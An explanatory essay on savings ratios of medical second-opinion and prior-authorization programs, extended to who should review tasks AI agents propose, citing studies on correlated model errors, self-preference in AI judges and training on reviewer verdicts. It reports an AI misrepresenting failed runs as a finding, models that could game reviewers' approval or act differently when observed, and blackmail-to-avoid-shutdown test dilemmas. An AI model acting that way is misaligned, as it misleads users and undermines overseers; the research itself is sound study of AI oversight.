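People who run or sell review programs often sum up their value as a savings ratio, the money saved for each dollar spent. The ratio depends on which savings and costs whoever calculates it chooses to count, so a program that loses money can still appear worthwhile, with a ratio above 1 to 1.

### How to build a savings ratio

Suppose a health plan pays for 100 second opinions at $300 each, including the cost of running the program. The consultants oppose 16 operations, and 11 of those patients go without surgery. If each operation would have cost $8,000, the plan spends $30,000 and saves $88,000 on surgery, or about $2.90 for each dollar spent.

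Half of the 11 patients may have the operation later, because their symptoms get worse or another surgeon recommends it. In that case, the plan saves only $44,000, and the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1. An evaluator who stops counting after a few months will miss these later operations.

Patients who put off surgery usually need other treatment in the meantime. If that costs $800 for each of the 11, the savings fall to $35,200. All 100 patients also had to travel to another doctor and wait there. If each lost $100 worth of time, the full cost of the program is $40,000, which is more than it saves.

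| What the evaluator counts | Savings | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 operations averted | $88,000 | $30,000 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Half of those patients have surgery later | $44,000 | $30,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Other treatment for all 11 | $35,200 | $30,000 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Time lost by all 100 patients | $35,200 | $40,000 | 0.9 to 1 |

Other omissions are harder to measure in money. A patient who needed the operation may spend months in pain, and the first surgeon may spend unpaid time sending records. Patients who did not need surgery avoid its pain and risk, and most ratios leave out that benefit too.

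Deterrence could outweigh all of these. If surgeons who expect review propose five fewer operations, the plan saves another $40,000, which is more than the consultations saved after the corrections. The ratio therefore depends heavily on deterrence, the effect that evaluators find hardest to measure.

According to the Institute of Medicine, many utilization review firms calculated savings by subtracting the hospital days they authorized from the days doctors requested, then multiplying the difference by the average cost of a day. A doctor who needed five days could ask for seven, and the firm would claim credit for two days that nobody had intended to use. The last days of a stay also tend to cost less than average, because the patient needs less care by then.

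Preventing a hospital day may save less than the price of that day, because the hospital still has to pay for the building and much of the staff, and it may raise its charges to cover them. The evaluation of Michigan's program for the Service Employees International Union excluded these fixed costs from the savings but did not subtract the cost of alternative care. It found a ratio of savings to costs of 2.27 to 1. RCA estimated 4 to 1 for its program, and Deere estimated 11 to 1. The programs differed, so differences in accounting may explain only part of the gap.

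### The ratios claimed for second opinions

Witnesses at the 1985 hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, and the documents printed with it, gave much higher ratios for second opinions than the corrected example did.

| Program or operation | Claimed savings per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Cornell's mandatory programs | $2.63 |
| Michigan auto workers' voluntary program | $3 |
| Owens-Illinois, 1983 | More than $4 |
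| Massachusetts Medicaid | $4.33 |
| Cornell study of 11 operations, 1984 | $5.63 |
| Hysterectomy | $11 |
| Wisconsin Medicaid, 1981 | $22 |
| Heart bypass surgery | $25 |

A third of the $2.63 came from productivity gains, since people who avoid an operation miss less work. The medical savings alone were about $1.75 per dollar. The productivity gains go to workers and employers, and they would be small in Medicare, where most patients have retired.

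The ratio of savings to cost for heart bypass surgery is high largely because the operation is expensive. Thomas Graboys, the Harvard cardiologist, put its cost at $20,000. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Medicare second opinion would cost about $150, with $80 for the consultant and $70 for administration. At those prices, a ratio of 25 to 1 requires averting about 19 operations per 100 consultations. Averting as many $3,000 operations would give a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

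Owens-Illinois counted 97 avoided operations from 459 second opinions. In 22 of the 97, the consultant had supported the operation but the patient decided against it. Some of these patients may have learned about an alternative from the program's nurses, but others would probably have declined surgery even without the program. An Owens-Illinois executive and a director of the firm that ran the program wrote the article reporting these results, so both had an interest in showing a success.

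The Massachusetts ratio depends almost entirely on deterrence. The agency that ran Medicare told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that surgery rates for the listed operations had fallen 23.8 percent, but that consultants' advice accounted for a net fall of only 1.7 percent. In the invented health plan, averting 1.7 operations per 100 consultations would save $13,600 at a cost of $30,000. The Massachusetts program was a good investment only if it also caused most of the remaining fall.

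Tonsillectomies account for much of that fall. CBO left them out because they mattered little to Medicare, and estimated a 7.5 percent reduction for the other seven operations. A ratio for the whole Massachusetts program is therefore a poor guide to what second opinions would save on hysterectomies or disc operations.

Lindsey and Newhouse concluded in 1990 that the value of second opinion programs was still an open question, because they found gaps in the design or accounting of every study they reviewed. The Institute of Medicine committee had reached a similar view in 1989. It thought the evidence that second opinions contained costs was weaker than the already imperfect evidence for other kinds of utilization review.

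These weaknesses make it unreasonable to rely on a ratio of 5 or 10 to 1, especially when the evaluator counted every postponed operation as permanently avoided. They do not show that the programs lost money, and a study without a control group can miss savings if surgery would otherwise have increased.

CBO's estimate for Medicare, which the Senate Special Committee on Aging printed with its hearing, was unusually complete. CBO assumed that mandatory second opinions would reduce ten kinds of surgery by 7.5 percent and save $485 million in 1986. It then subtracted $185 million that Medicare's new peer review organizations would save anyway. Other treatment would cost $30 million, consultants $95 million and administration another $95 million, leaving a net saving of $80 million.

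That is a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. Without the existing reviewers, it would have been about 2.3 to 1. Much of the value of second opinions therefore depended on whether someone else was already reviewing the same operations. CBO called its Medicare estimate "very uncertain" and said the costs could exceed the savings. No study had measured the effect of a mandatory program on older patients, so CBO had used the 7.5 percent figure from Massachusetts Medicaid. Senator Heinz had opened the hearing by saying that reducing unnecessary surgery in nine procedures could save Medicare up to $1 billion a year.

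### How the programs ended

In 1983 the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that mandatory second opinions in Medicare and Medicaid would save $157 million a year, and it urged the agency that ran Medicare to adopt them. Seven states already required second opinions in their Medicaid programs, and three of them claimed substantial savings. The agency refused, saying that experience with such programs was limited and it needed more analysis.

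By the time of the 1985 hearing, the agency was relying on the peer review organizations instead. Its acting deputy administrator, James Scott, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that they would deter unnecessary surgery just as second opinions had in Massachusetts. Heinz asked whether the agency had worked out how much they would save. Scott replied that he hoped he was giving "a carefully reasoned analysis without any numbers." CBO later partly supported Scott by crediting the peer review organizations with more than a third of the gross savings, but its estimate still left some savings to a second opinion program.

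In 1986 the agency changed course and proposed requiring every state's Medicaid program to get second opinions for at least ten common elective operations. A state could avoid the requirement if its existing review was cost-effective and prevented unnecessary surgery. Congress then barred the agency from issuing a final rule until 180 days after it reported on the subject. The report appeared in June 1989 without recommendations, and in 1990 the agency tentatively decided to drop the proposal.

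Fourteen states had mandatory second opinion programs that year. Most of the others used precertification, in which someone must notify the state's reviewers before treatment. Of the 34 states with precertification, 22 had considered a mandatory second opinion program, and 14 of those 22 had no plans to introduce one. Almost half of those 14 had concluded that it would not be cost-effective.

Michigan had other reasons for stopping its second-opinion program in 1990 besides patients ignoring the advice and doctors changing their habits. Its separate review of hospital admissions had found about 3 percent of the operations it checked to be unnecessary. Combining the two programs would save $60,000, reduce confusion for doctors and patients, and let the state apply up-to-date criteria instead of relying on what each consultant knew. The $60,000 was tiny beside the $3.7 million in annual savings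 that Michigan had attributed to second opinions in 1981, so officials must have expected admission review to prevent about as much surgery.

Wisconsin evaluated its program three times, with weaker results each time. The 1981 evaluation reported savings of $22 for every dollar spent and $2.8 million a year. In 1985 the program only broke even. By early 1991, researchers at the University of Wisconsin had examined two of the ten operations on the state's list. The program had reduced surgery for both, but its savings exceeded its costs for only one.

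In July 1992 the HHS Office of Inspector General reversed its position and published a report supporting the decision to drop the requirement, though it maintained that the evidence in 1986 had been clear enough to justify one. Only three of the 14 states had recently evaluated their programs, and the results conflicted. The lack of data also made the proposed exemption unworkable, because the agency could not judge whether another form of review was as good as second opinions without knowing what second opinions achieved.

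Buck and Silverman's *Use of Utilization Management Methods in State Medicaid Programs* (1996) reported a 1993 survey in which 15 state Medicaid programs still covered or required second opinions. None of the 11 states that answered a question about penalties reduced payment when a patient skipped the second opinion. In 1990, ten states had paid nothing toward surgery in such cases, so some may have dropped their penalties by 1993, or officials may have understood the question differently.

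In the survey, state officials also rated each kind of review on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no significant effect on costs and 5 meant a strong benefit. Second opinions scored 3.8 and preadmission certification 4.3. Few officials had an evaluation to base their ratings on, so the scores mostly reflect how much confidence they still had in each program.

### Why the savings shrank

Perhaps the programs never saved much, and this became clear as accounting improved. Or perhaps they worked so well at first that surgeons stopped proposing doubtful operations, leaving few for consultants to catch.

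Wisconsin's results fit either explanation. The university researchers subtracted administrative and consultation costs and compared the medical bills of patients who had surgery with those of patients who decided against it. If the 1981 evaluators were less thorough, the $22 figure was too high. But a program that saved a lot in its first years could also show these results if its remaining consultations cost as much as before and found fewer mistakes.

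Insurers reported that consultants now confirmed most recommendations, which is consistent with a change in practice. Discounts for utilization review also shrank. The Institute of Medicine heard that actuaries had at first reduced premiums by 5 to 10 percent for employers that adopted review, but later by only 1 to 5 percent for new adopters. One proposed reason was that other payers' reviewers had already changed local doctors' habits, so late adopters had benefited before paying for any review. Another was that the actuaries had underestimated how much outpatient spending and hospital prices would rise.

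The state figures do not show a simple success. Consultants in Boston opposed 7.7 percent of operations in the Massachusetts program's first year, before surgeons had much time to adapt. Michigan's consultants still opposed 10.6 percent around 1990. Doubtful cases were therefore fairly uncommon in the Massachusetts program from the start, and Michigan's program still had them after a decade.

The early ratios were probably too high, and the consultants' direct effect was modest throughout. Surgeons may also have become more careful, but nobody measured this well enough to estimate the savings. Cheaper forms of review then began to catch some of the same bad recommendations. If admission review would catch half the bad recommendations anyway, a second opinion program loses half its direct savings, even if surgeons and consultants behave as before.

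### What prior authorization costs now

Review firms and insurers pay only part of the cost of review, because doctors' offices have to spend time and money answering them. The Institute of Medicine reported that the Mayo Clinic expected to spend at least $500,000 on meeting utilization review requirements in 1988. In an American Medical Association survey from that period with a low response rate, one-fifth of the doctors who replied said that they and their staff spent more than six hours a day on complex paperwork for patients' health plans.

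Prior authorization now involves far more requests, and Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million in 2024. Brot and colleagues assumed that each drug request costs the doctor's office $18.53 and the insurer $3.95. At those rates, the 2024 requests would have cost doctors' offices about $980 million and insurers about $210 million, or about $1.2 billion in total. This estimate is rough because a request to admit a patient to a rehabilitation hospital may take much longer than one for a drug.

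The insurer pays less than a fifth of the cost of handling each request. Suppose that reviewing a certain scan saves an average of $10 per request. The insurer spends about $4 of its own and comes out about $6 ahead, but the insurer and the doctor's office together spend about $22. An insurer that looks only at its own accounts will keep reviewing that scan and will report $2.50 saved for every dollar it spends.

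Electronic requests could reduce the cost of prior authorization for both sides, but a lower cost per request also makes it easier for insurers to require authorization for more services, which could increase total paperwork.

### When to review fewer cases

Reviewing one more case is worthwhile if the chance of averting an unnecessary service, multiplied by the net benefit of averting it, exceeds the full cost of the review. In the invented health plan, a $300 consultation about an $8,000 operation has to avert at least 3.75 operations per 100 consultations to cover its cost. If half of the patients who initially avoid surgery have it later, at least 7.5 patients per 100 have to avoid it initially.

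An average ratio can hide reviews that fail this test. Suppose that, as in Massachusetts, consultants oppose 4 percent of gallbladder removals and 26 percent of disc operations. Suppose also that half of those patients go without surgery and that both operations cost $8,000. One hundred gallbladder consultations then save $16,000 and cost $30,000, while 100 disc consultations save $104,000 at the same cost. Together they save $2 for every dollar spent, but dropping the gallbladder consultations would raise the plan's net savings from $60,000 to $74,000.

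Broad review can be expensive. Oregon required a second opinion for every elective inpatient operation, but its consultants opposed only 0.59 percent of these operations, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. If each consultation cost $300, the program would have to save more than $50,000 per opposed operation to cover the consultants' bill. Oregon reported savings of $394,982 in the year to June 1987. If that figure was right, most of the savings probably came from surgeons proposing fewer operations.

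A payer can also screen requests before paying for a consultation. By 1989, purchasers were telling the Institute of Medicine committee that sending every patient for a second opinion without a screen was wasteful. In the invented plan, after the table's corrections, each averted operation saves $3,200 and each consultation costs $400, including the patient's time. Sending all 100 patients to a consultant averts 11 operations and loses $4,800. Suppose a nurse first reads the 100 requests for $20 each and sends only 30 patients. The screened program gains $14,800 if those 30 include nine of the 11 patients who would forgo surgery, and $8,400 if they include only seven.

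A poor screen is less acceptable when each mistake is expensive. If averting an operation were worth the full $8,000, consulting all 100 patients would gain $48,000, even after counting their time. The screened program would gain $58,000 if it caught nine of the 11, but only $42,000 if it caught seven. Reviewing every case therefore makes sense when mistakes are expensive, review is cheap, and nobody can tell in advance which cases are doubtful.

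Spine surgery is a plausible target for review today because it is expensive and surgeons often disagree about it. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes an insurer's program after which surgery fell 29 percent and total spine costs per member fell 12 percent, for a net saving of more than $14 million in a year. Spending on physiatrists, who treat such problems without surgery, rose 69 percent, and spending on injections rose 4 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the program may not have caused all the savings. But the comparison included replacement care, which many early second opinion studies did not. In another insurer's program, costs before surgery rose 83 percent.

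*Cost-effectiveness of a second opinion program on spine surgeries* also found savings, from the hospital's perspective, among 1,088 patients who agreed to a second opinion and completed two years of follow-up. Two years is long enough to count many operations that were only postponed. But a hospital's accounts leave out most of what patients spend on travel and lose by missing work, and patients who refused the second opinion or dropped out may have had different results.

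A narrow list of operations to review can weaken deterrence, because surgeons know which operations nobody will check. The payer can limit this by reviewing a small random sample of the other operations. Even a small risk of review can change behavior, as it did in Medicare's hospital audits. The payer can also use the sample to identify operations that have become doubtful enough to add to the list, including ones that used to be on it.

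## Who could review the tasks an AI proposes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and it can also propose further tasks. A programmer who asks an agent to fix one fault may also get a recommendation to rewrite the whole program, even though the rest of it works. A manager who asks for a market study may get a report that recommends more research. Users often lack the time or skill to judge such advice, and the outcome may not show whether the extra work was needed. If the rewritten program runs well, the old one might have run just as well, much as a patient can recover from surgery to remove a healthy appendix.

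The agent's maker may also earn more if the user agrees to a proposed task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's price for its model Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written. A rewrite in which the model read 2 million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost the customer $24.

Comparing the agent with a surgeon is an inference from these similarities, and the medical figures don't show how many AI proposals are unwanted. Some evidence suggests that AI can generate a lot of unwanted work. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws with AI, reports that the curl project permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. Each report was in effect a proposal that someone spend time on a repair. But people chose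 to send those reports, so the figure reflects their behavior as well as the AI's.

Research can also cost a lot and produce little. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a new way to train AI models. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best results achieved only 15 percent of the gain from a technique that human researchers had found. A customer who could not compare the results with that technique might well have paid for another round.

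### Where the comparison with surgeons breaks down

A surgeon earns a fee for the operation, but an AI agent may gain nothing from the work it proposes. It may still propose too much because it is wrong about what would help. For AI, whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent may therefore matter more than who pays the reviewer.

The maker's financial interest in extra work is also less clear than the surgeon's. A flat subscription resembles capitation in medicine, because extra work uses the maker's computing time but brings in no extra money. Makers also compete on efficiency. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that the company's new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, so customers can get more done within their usage limits.

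Mistakes in software are often easier to reverse than mistakes in surgery, such as removing a gallbladder unnecessarily, because a company can keep the old program and go back to it. A bad proposal that reviewers miss is therefore less serious, though the company has still paid for the rewrite and for the time its staff spent on it.

### One proposal, from the agent to the user

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its monthly billing report. The agent finds and fixes one slow step, then proposes rewriting the entire billing program.

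A reviewer needs a proposal specific enough to check. It should set out what the agent would change, what the work would cost, and the evidence that the company needs it. A reviewer can check whether the program has failed six times since June, but a statement that the code is outdated is too vague to be much use.

The reviewer should see the company's request in its original words, along with the code, the test results and any record of failures. If the reviewer saw only the agent's summary, the review would have the same weakness as utilization review, in which a nurse relied on the doctor's account of the patient.

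An AI experiment shows why reviewers need the raw evidence. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their work at the research group Epoch AI. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the write-up might have approved a follow-up study without spotting the mistake, which the settings could have revealed.

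It is less obvious whether the reviewer should see the agent's argument for the proposal. The argument may include a fact the reviewer would otherwise miss, but it may also lead the reviewer to the agent's conclusion. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) withheld it in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Their AI reviewers got a description of the fault and the proposed repair, and could read the code and run tests, but did not see the messages of the agent that wrote the repair. A company could also ask for a verdict before the reviewer sees the argument and another after. If the verdict changes, the user can look at what changed it.

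A reviewer can suggest changes to a proposal as well as approve or reject it. Utilization reviewers shortened far more hospital stays than they refused. A reviewer of the billing proposal could likewise recommend a smaller repair, or no further work because the first fix already did what the company had asked.

If the user decides whether a task goes ahead after the review, the review works like a second surgical opinion. If the company's software blocks any task that the reviewer rejects, the review works like prior authorization, and a false rejection does more damage. The user usually knows best what the work is for, but the department that pays for it may also want a say in the decision.

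### Four possible reviewers

To review the proposed tasks, the company could use the same model again, another model from the same maker, a rival maker's model, or a person. The table compares these options, based partly on inferences from how companies build and sell these systems.

| Reviewer | Why it might miss the agent's mistakes | Who earns from the proposed task | What it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
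| The same model | It has the same training | The reviewer's own maker | A fresh start, without the agent's earlier reasoning |
| Another model from the same company | It probably shares training data and methods | The reviewer's own maker | A different level of skill |
| A rival company's model | Companies train on much of the same public text | A competitor | Different training choices and a different degree of strictness |
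| A person | They may lack the time or expertise to check | Depends on the person's employer | Knowledge of what the work is for |

AI reviewers often come from the same product as the agent whose work they review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the changes that could be attributed to an AI agent, 248,641, or 8.8 percent, received at least one AI review, and 1.6 percent received one from a different product.

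Among AI-reviewed changes, 95.7 percent of those from Copilot had a reviewer from the same product, compared with 54.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. These figures may overstate how independent the reviewers were, because products with different names can run on the same company's model.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The reason to use a different model is that it might notice what the agent missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match 33 percent of the time. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the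 rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

Using a different company's model helped only a little. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company made matching errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first dataset and about 7 points more often in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the first dataset, where an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on errors. The most accurate reviewer available may therefore be among the most likely to repeat an accurate agent's mistakes.

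Models from different companies may also not be independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Multiple-choice questions also leave few ways to be wrong, while a reviewer of a software project can overlook many different things.

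Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this similarity affects a model's judgment of other models. They measured similarity as follows:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more often than this and rises as their mistakes become more alike.

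Nine models then judged the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since accurate judges resemble accurate models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

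Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. In a more recent comparison, from November 2026, Shen and colleagues had three Anthropic models review 90 repairs that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used set of tools for building websites. By the researchers' corrected labels, 55 of the repairs were wrong.

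Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three models, rejected 29 of the 55 wrong repairs at its medium effort setting. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, rejected 27 at high effort. Haiku caught five of the 26 wrong repairs that Opus accepted, but it would have caught about half of them if the two models' misses had been unrelated.

This doesn't prove that the two models share a blind spot, because some repairs are harder for any reviewer to judge. In an additional analysis, the researchers found that catches depended far more on the repair than on the model or effort setting used to review it. Either way, a company that added Haiku as a second check on Opus would have caught 34 of the 55, rather than the roughly 42 it might expect from two independent reviewers.

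There is less evidence on how far people's mistakes overlap with those of AI. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. That suggests adding a person would bring more variety than adding another model, though it does not show that the person would judge a software proposal correctly.

### Models that favor their own work

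An AI reviewer may also lean toward approving a proposal because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. This bias is hard to measure because a model may also rank its own answer highly when that answer really is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research showing that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Several models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answer more favorably than outside models did.

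The models also favored answers from their own family by about the same amount, which is a reason not to use another model from the same company as the reviewer. The bias persisted when the researchers hid the names, and fell by only about 8 percent when they revealed which model had written each answer. The models were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or reasoning.

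Written criteria do not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in models that graded answers against a checklist. On medical and programming tasks, the bias was stronger for longer answers, which are probably harder to check. A long, detailed proposal might therefore get an easier review from the model that wrote it.

More capable models may not be fairer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models for bias toward their own output. Greater ability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

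These comparisons were between models, but the same bias could work against people. If a programmer proposes leaving the billing program alone and an agent proposes rewriting it, a reviewer that favors work like its own could choose the agent's proposal even when the programmer has the better argument.

### How well AI reviewers judge code

Independence is of little use if the reviewer cannot tell good work from bad. Most tests of AI reviewers measure how well they judge whether finished code is correct. Correctness is easier to define than whether anybody needed the code.

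In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Seven of the reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but also rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct code. The reviewers accepted the correct piece and rejected the wrong one in only 4 to 19 percent of pairs.

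A rival company's model may therefore reject more code without being better at telling wrong code from correct code. Each of the ten rejected wrong code at most 15 percentage points more often than correct code. The consultants in the earlier second-opinion example rejected 70 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones, a gap of 60 points.

Shen and colleagues got better but still modest results from reviewers that could run tests. The reviewers accepted 45 to 78 percent of the wrong repairs and rejected 6 to 20 percent of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting. More effort helped, with Opus accepting 67 percent of the wrong repairs at low effort and 45 percent at high effort. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product relies on such reviews, so they had no obvious reason to make the reviewers look bad.

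But these reviewers may have been better than the figures suggest. The researchers counted a repair as wrong if it failed a strict set of tests. A later check by an AI model found that the original request may not have required what the tests checked for in 32 of the 55 wrong repairs. It found only six where the request clearly did require it, and Opus at medium or high effort caught five of those.

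In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong repair, the reviewer described the defect that made the repair wrong and accepted it anyway. The disagreement in these cases was about whether the defect mattered, much as two surgeons can agree on the research and still give different advice. A reviewer of proposed tasks would have to judge whether a problem matters in nearly every case, which is a strong reason to show it the user's own statement of the goal.

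AI reviewers do much better on short programs with clear requirements. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated a study in which AI reviewers had appeared to reject most correct programs. Farrag found that the checking software had never run some of the tests, so programs with real defects had counted as correct. With more accurate labels, reviewers wrongly rejected only 3.7 percent of correct programs, or 5.9 percent when they also had to explain and fix the code. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests 93.1 percent of the time.

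AI reviewers also made different errors on different kinds of work. On designs for computer chips, *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that they rarely missed faults but often rejected correct designs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best systems caught only about a third of defects from real software projects, though two of the three systems tested could not run code. The paper recommended using AI to assist human reviewers and not letting it block changes.

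AI can also help a person review faster. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested AI on warnings from software that looks for bugs in code. The best method sorted real bugs from false alarms with 93 to 94 percent accuracy, and the AI's explanations cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. But a reviewer who reads the AI's explanation first judges the warning less independently, so some of the time saved may come from checking less.

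A more independent reviewer can make things worse if it is less skilled. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each model reviewed both sets. GPT-5.5's solutions improved when either model reviewed them, and improved more when Claude did. Neither model's reviews improved Claude's solutions. Harmful reviews replaced a working solution with one that failed. A reviewer that can only comment on a proposal could not replace it, but could still talk the user out of a good idea.

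### What a shared blind spot costs

An invented example shows how much a reviewer's independence can matter. An agent makes 100 proposals, and the user would decline 20 of them if they understood the work as well as an expert does. An independent reviewer that catches 70 percent of unwanted proposals finds 14 of the 20. Another reviewer is just as skilled but shares the agent's blind spot on 10 of the 20. It misses those 10 and catches 70 percent of the rest, so it finds 7.

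The table adds the assumption that both reviewers wrongly reject 10 percent of the 80 proposals that the user does want.

| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted proposals rejected | 14 | 7 |
| Wanted proposals rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Unwanted proposals approved | 6 | 13 |
| Share of approved proposals that are unwanted | 8% | 15% |

The second reviewer blocks just as many good proposals as the first but only half as many bad ones. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would never catch more than 10 of the 20 bad proposals. An independent reviewer with the same 70 percent catch rate would find about 9 of the 13 that slipped through.

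Asking the same model again may help even less than this example suggests. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews, and it reached the same verdict every time. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 16 percent.

The assumed 70 percent is also optimistic for difficult work, given how often reviewers in the recent tests accepted wrong code. The assumption that half of the cases fall into a shared blind spot is harder to judge. Haiku caught 49 percent of all the wrong repairs but only 19 percent of those that Opus had missed. This is a larger drop than in the example, but part of it is probably due to repairs that were difficult for any reviewer.

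*Refute-or-Promote* reports the most extreme case of shared error. More than 80 agents, including some instructed to argue against the claim, unanimously agreed that there was a security flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Where a test is possible, it may be more useful than another opinion. The company in the billing example could ask the agent to rewrite one small part first, then measure whether that part runs faster or fails less often.

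A company can also measure a reviewer's independence directly. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers. For proposed tasks, knowledgeable people would assess a sample of the agent's proposals without seeing the AI reviewer's verdicts, and the company would count how many of the unwanted ones the reviewer had caught. The sample has to include proposals the reviewer approved, since those contain the mistakes it shares with the agent.

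## Whether review would change what an AI proposes, and at what cost

Medical review works partly through the sentinel effect, in which doctors propose less because they expect someone to check. A surgeon whose recommendations keep failing review may lose income and the respect of colleagues. An AI agent has no income or reputation of its own to protect, and it may start each session with no record of what reviewers thought of its last proposal.

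Review can change what an agent proposes if the developer trains the model on reviewers' verdicts or somebody puts the verdicts in its instructions. Some models also behave differently when the text they receive suggests someone is observing them.

### Training on verdicts

Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a reward. Suppose the developer gives the model one point for each proposal that a reviewer approves and takes away c points for each one the reviewer rejects. Making no proposal earns nothing. If p is the chance of approval, a proposal gains points on average when:

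p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 0, a proposal that is sure to be rejected carries no penalty, so the AI has no incentive to withhold it. With c = 1, a proposal is worth making only if its chance of approval is above 50 percent, and with c = 4 the threshold is 80 percent. The penalty works like the audits in Shi's model of a hospital, which raised the threshold for admitting a patient. It has the same drawback, because an AI under a harsh penalty may stop mentioning faults that the user would have wanted to fix.

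The formula uses the chance that the reviewer approves, which may differ from the chance that the user needs the work. A model can raise its approval rate by proposing better tasks or by proposing the kind of unneeded task that the reviewer tends to miss. In the earlier invented example, an independent reviewer rejected 14 of 20 unwanted proposals and approved six. If training removes the 14, six unwanted tasks remain. If the model replaces the 14 with proposals that resemble the six, the user gets 20 approved but unwanted tasks. The approval rate rises in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

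Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) met a similar problem in *Teaching Claude Why* when they tried to correct misbehavior in invented dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting such temptations reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

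Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it hides a problem without doing much to solve it. They got better results by training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. This training worked as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best in a separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

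These experiments tested ethics, so they are only indirect evidence about unneeded work, but they suggest that a model learns poorly from a bare "rejected". A developer could instead train the model on the reviewer's reasons, for example that the billing report already runs fast enough and a rewrite would gain the company nothing. To find out whether the model had learned to make better proposals, the developer would need to test it on other kinds of work, with reviewers whose verdicts were not used in training.

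### Verdicts in the instructions

A company that cannot retrain a model can still change the model's instructions. It might tell the agent that reviewers rejected the last five rewrites because the old programs worked. This could improve the next proposal, but the effect would probably end when someone deleted the instruction. The instruction could also improve only the proposal's wording. An agent told that reviewers look for past failures may start to describe harmless warnings as failures, much as some doctors exaggerate a patient's symptoms to get care covered.

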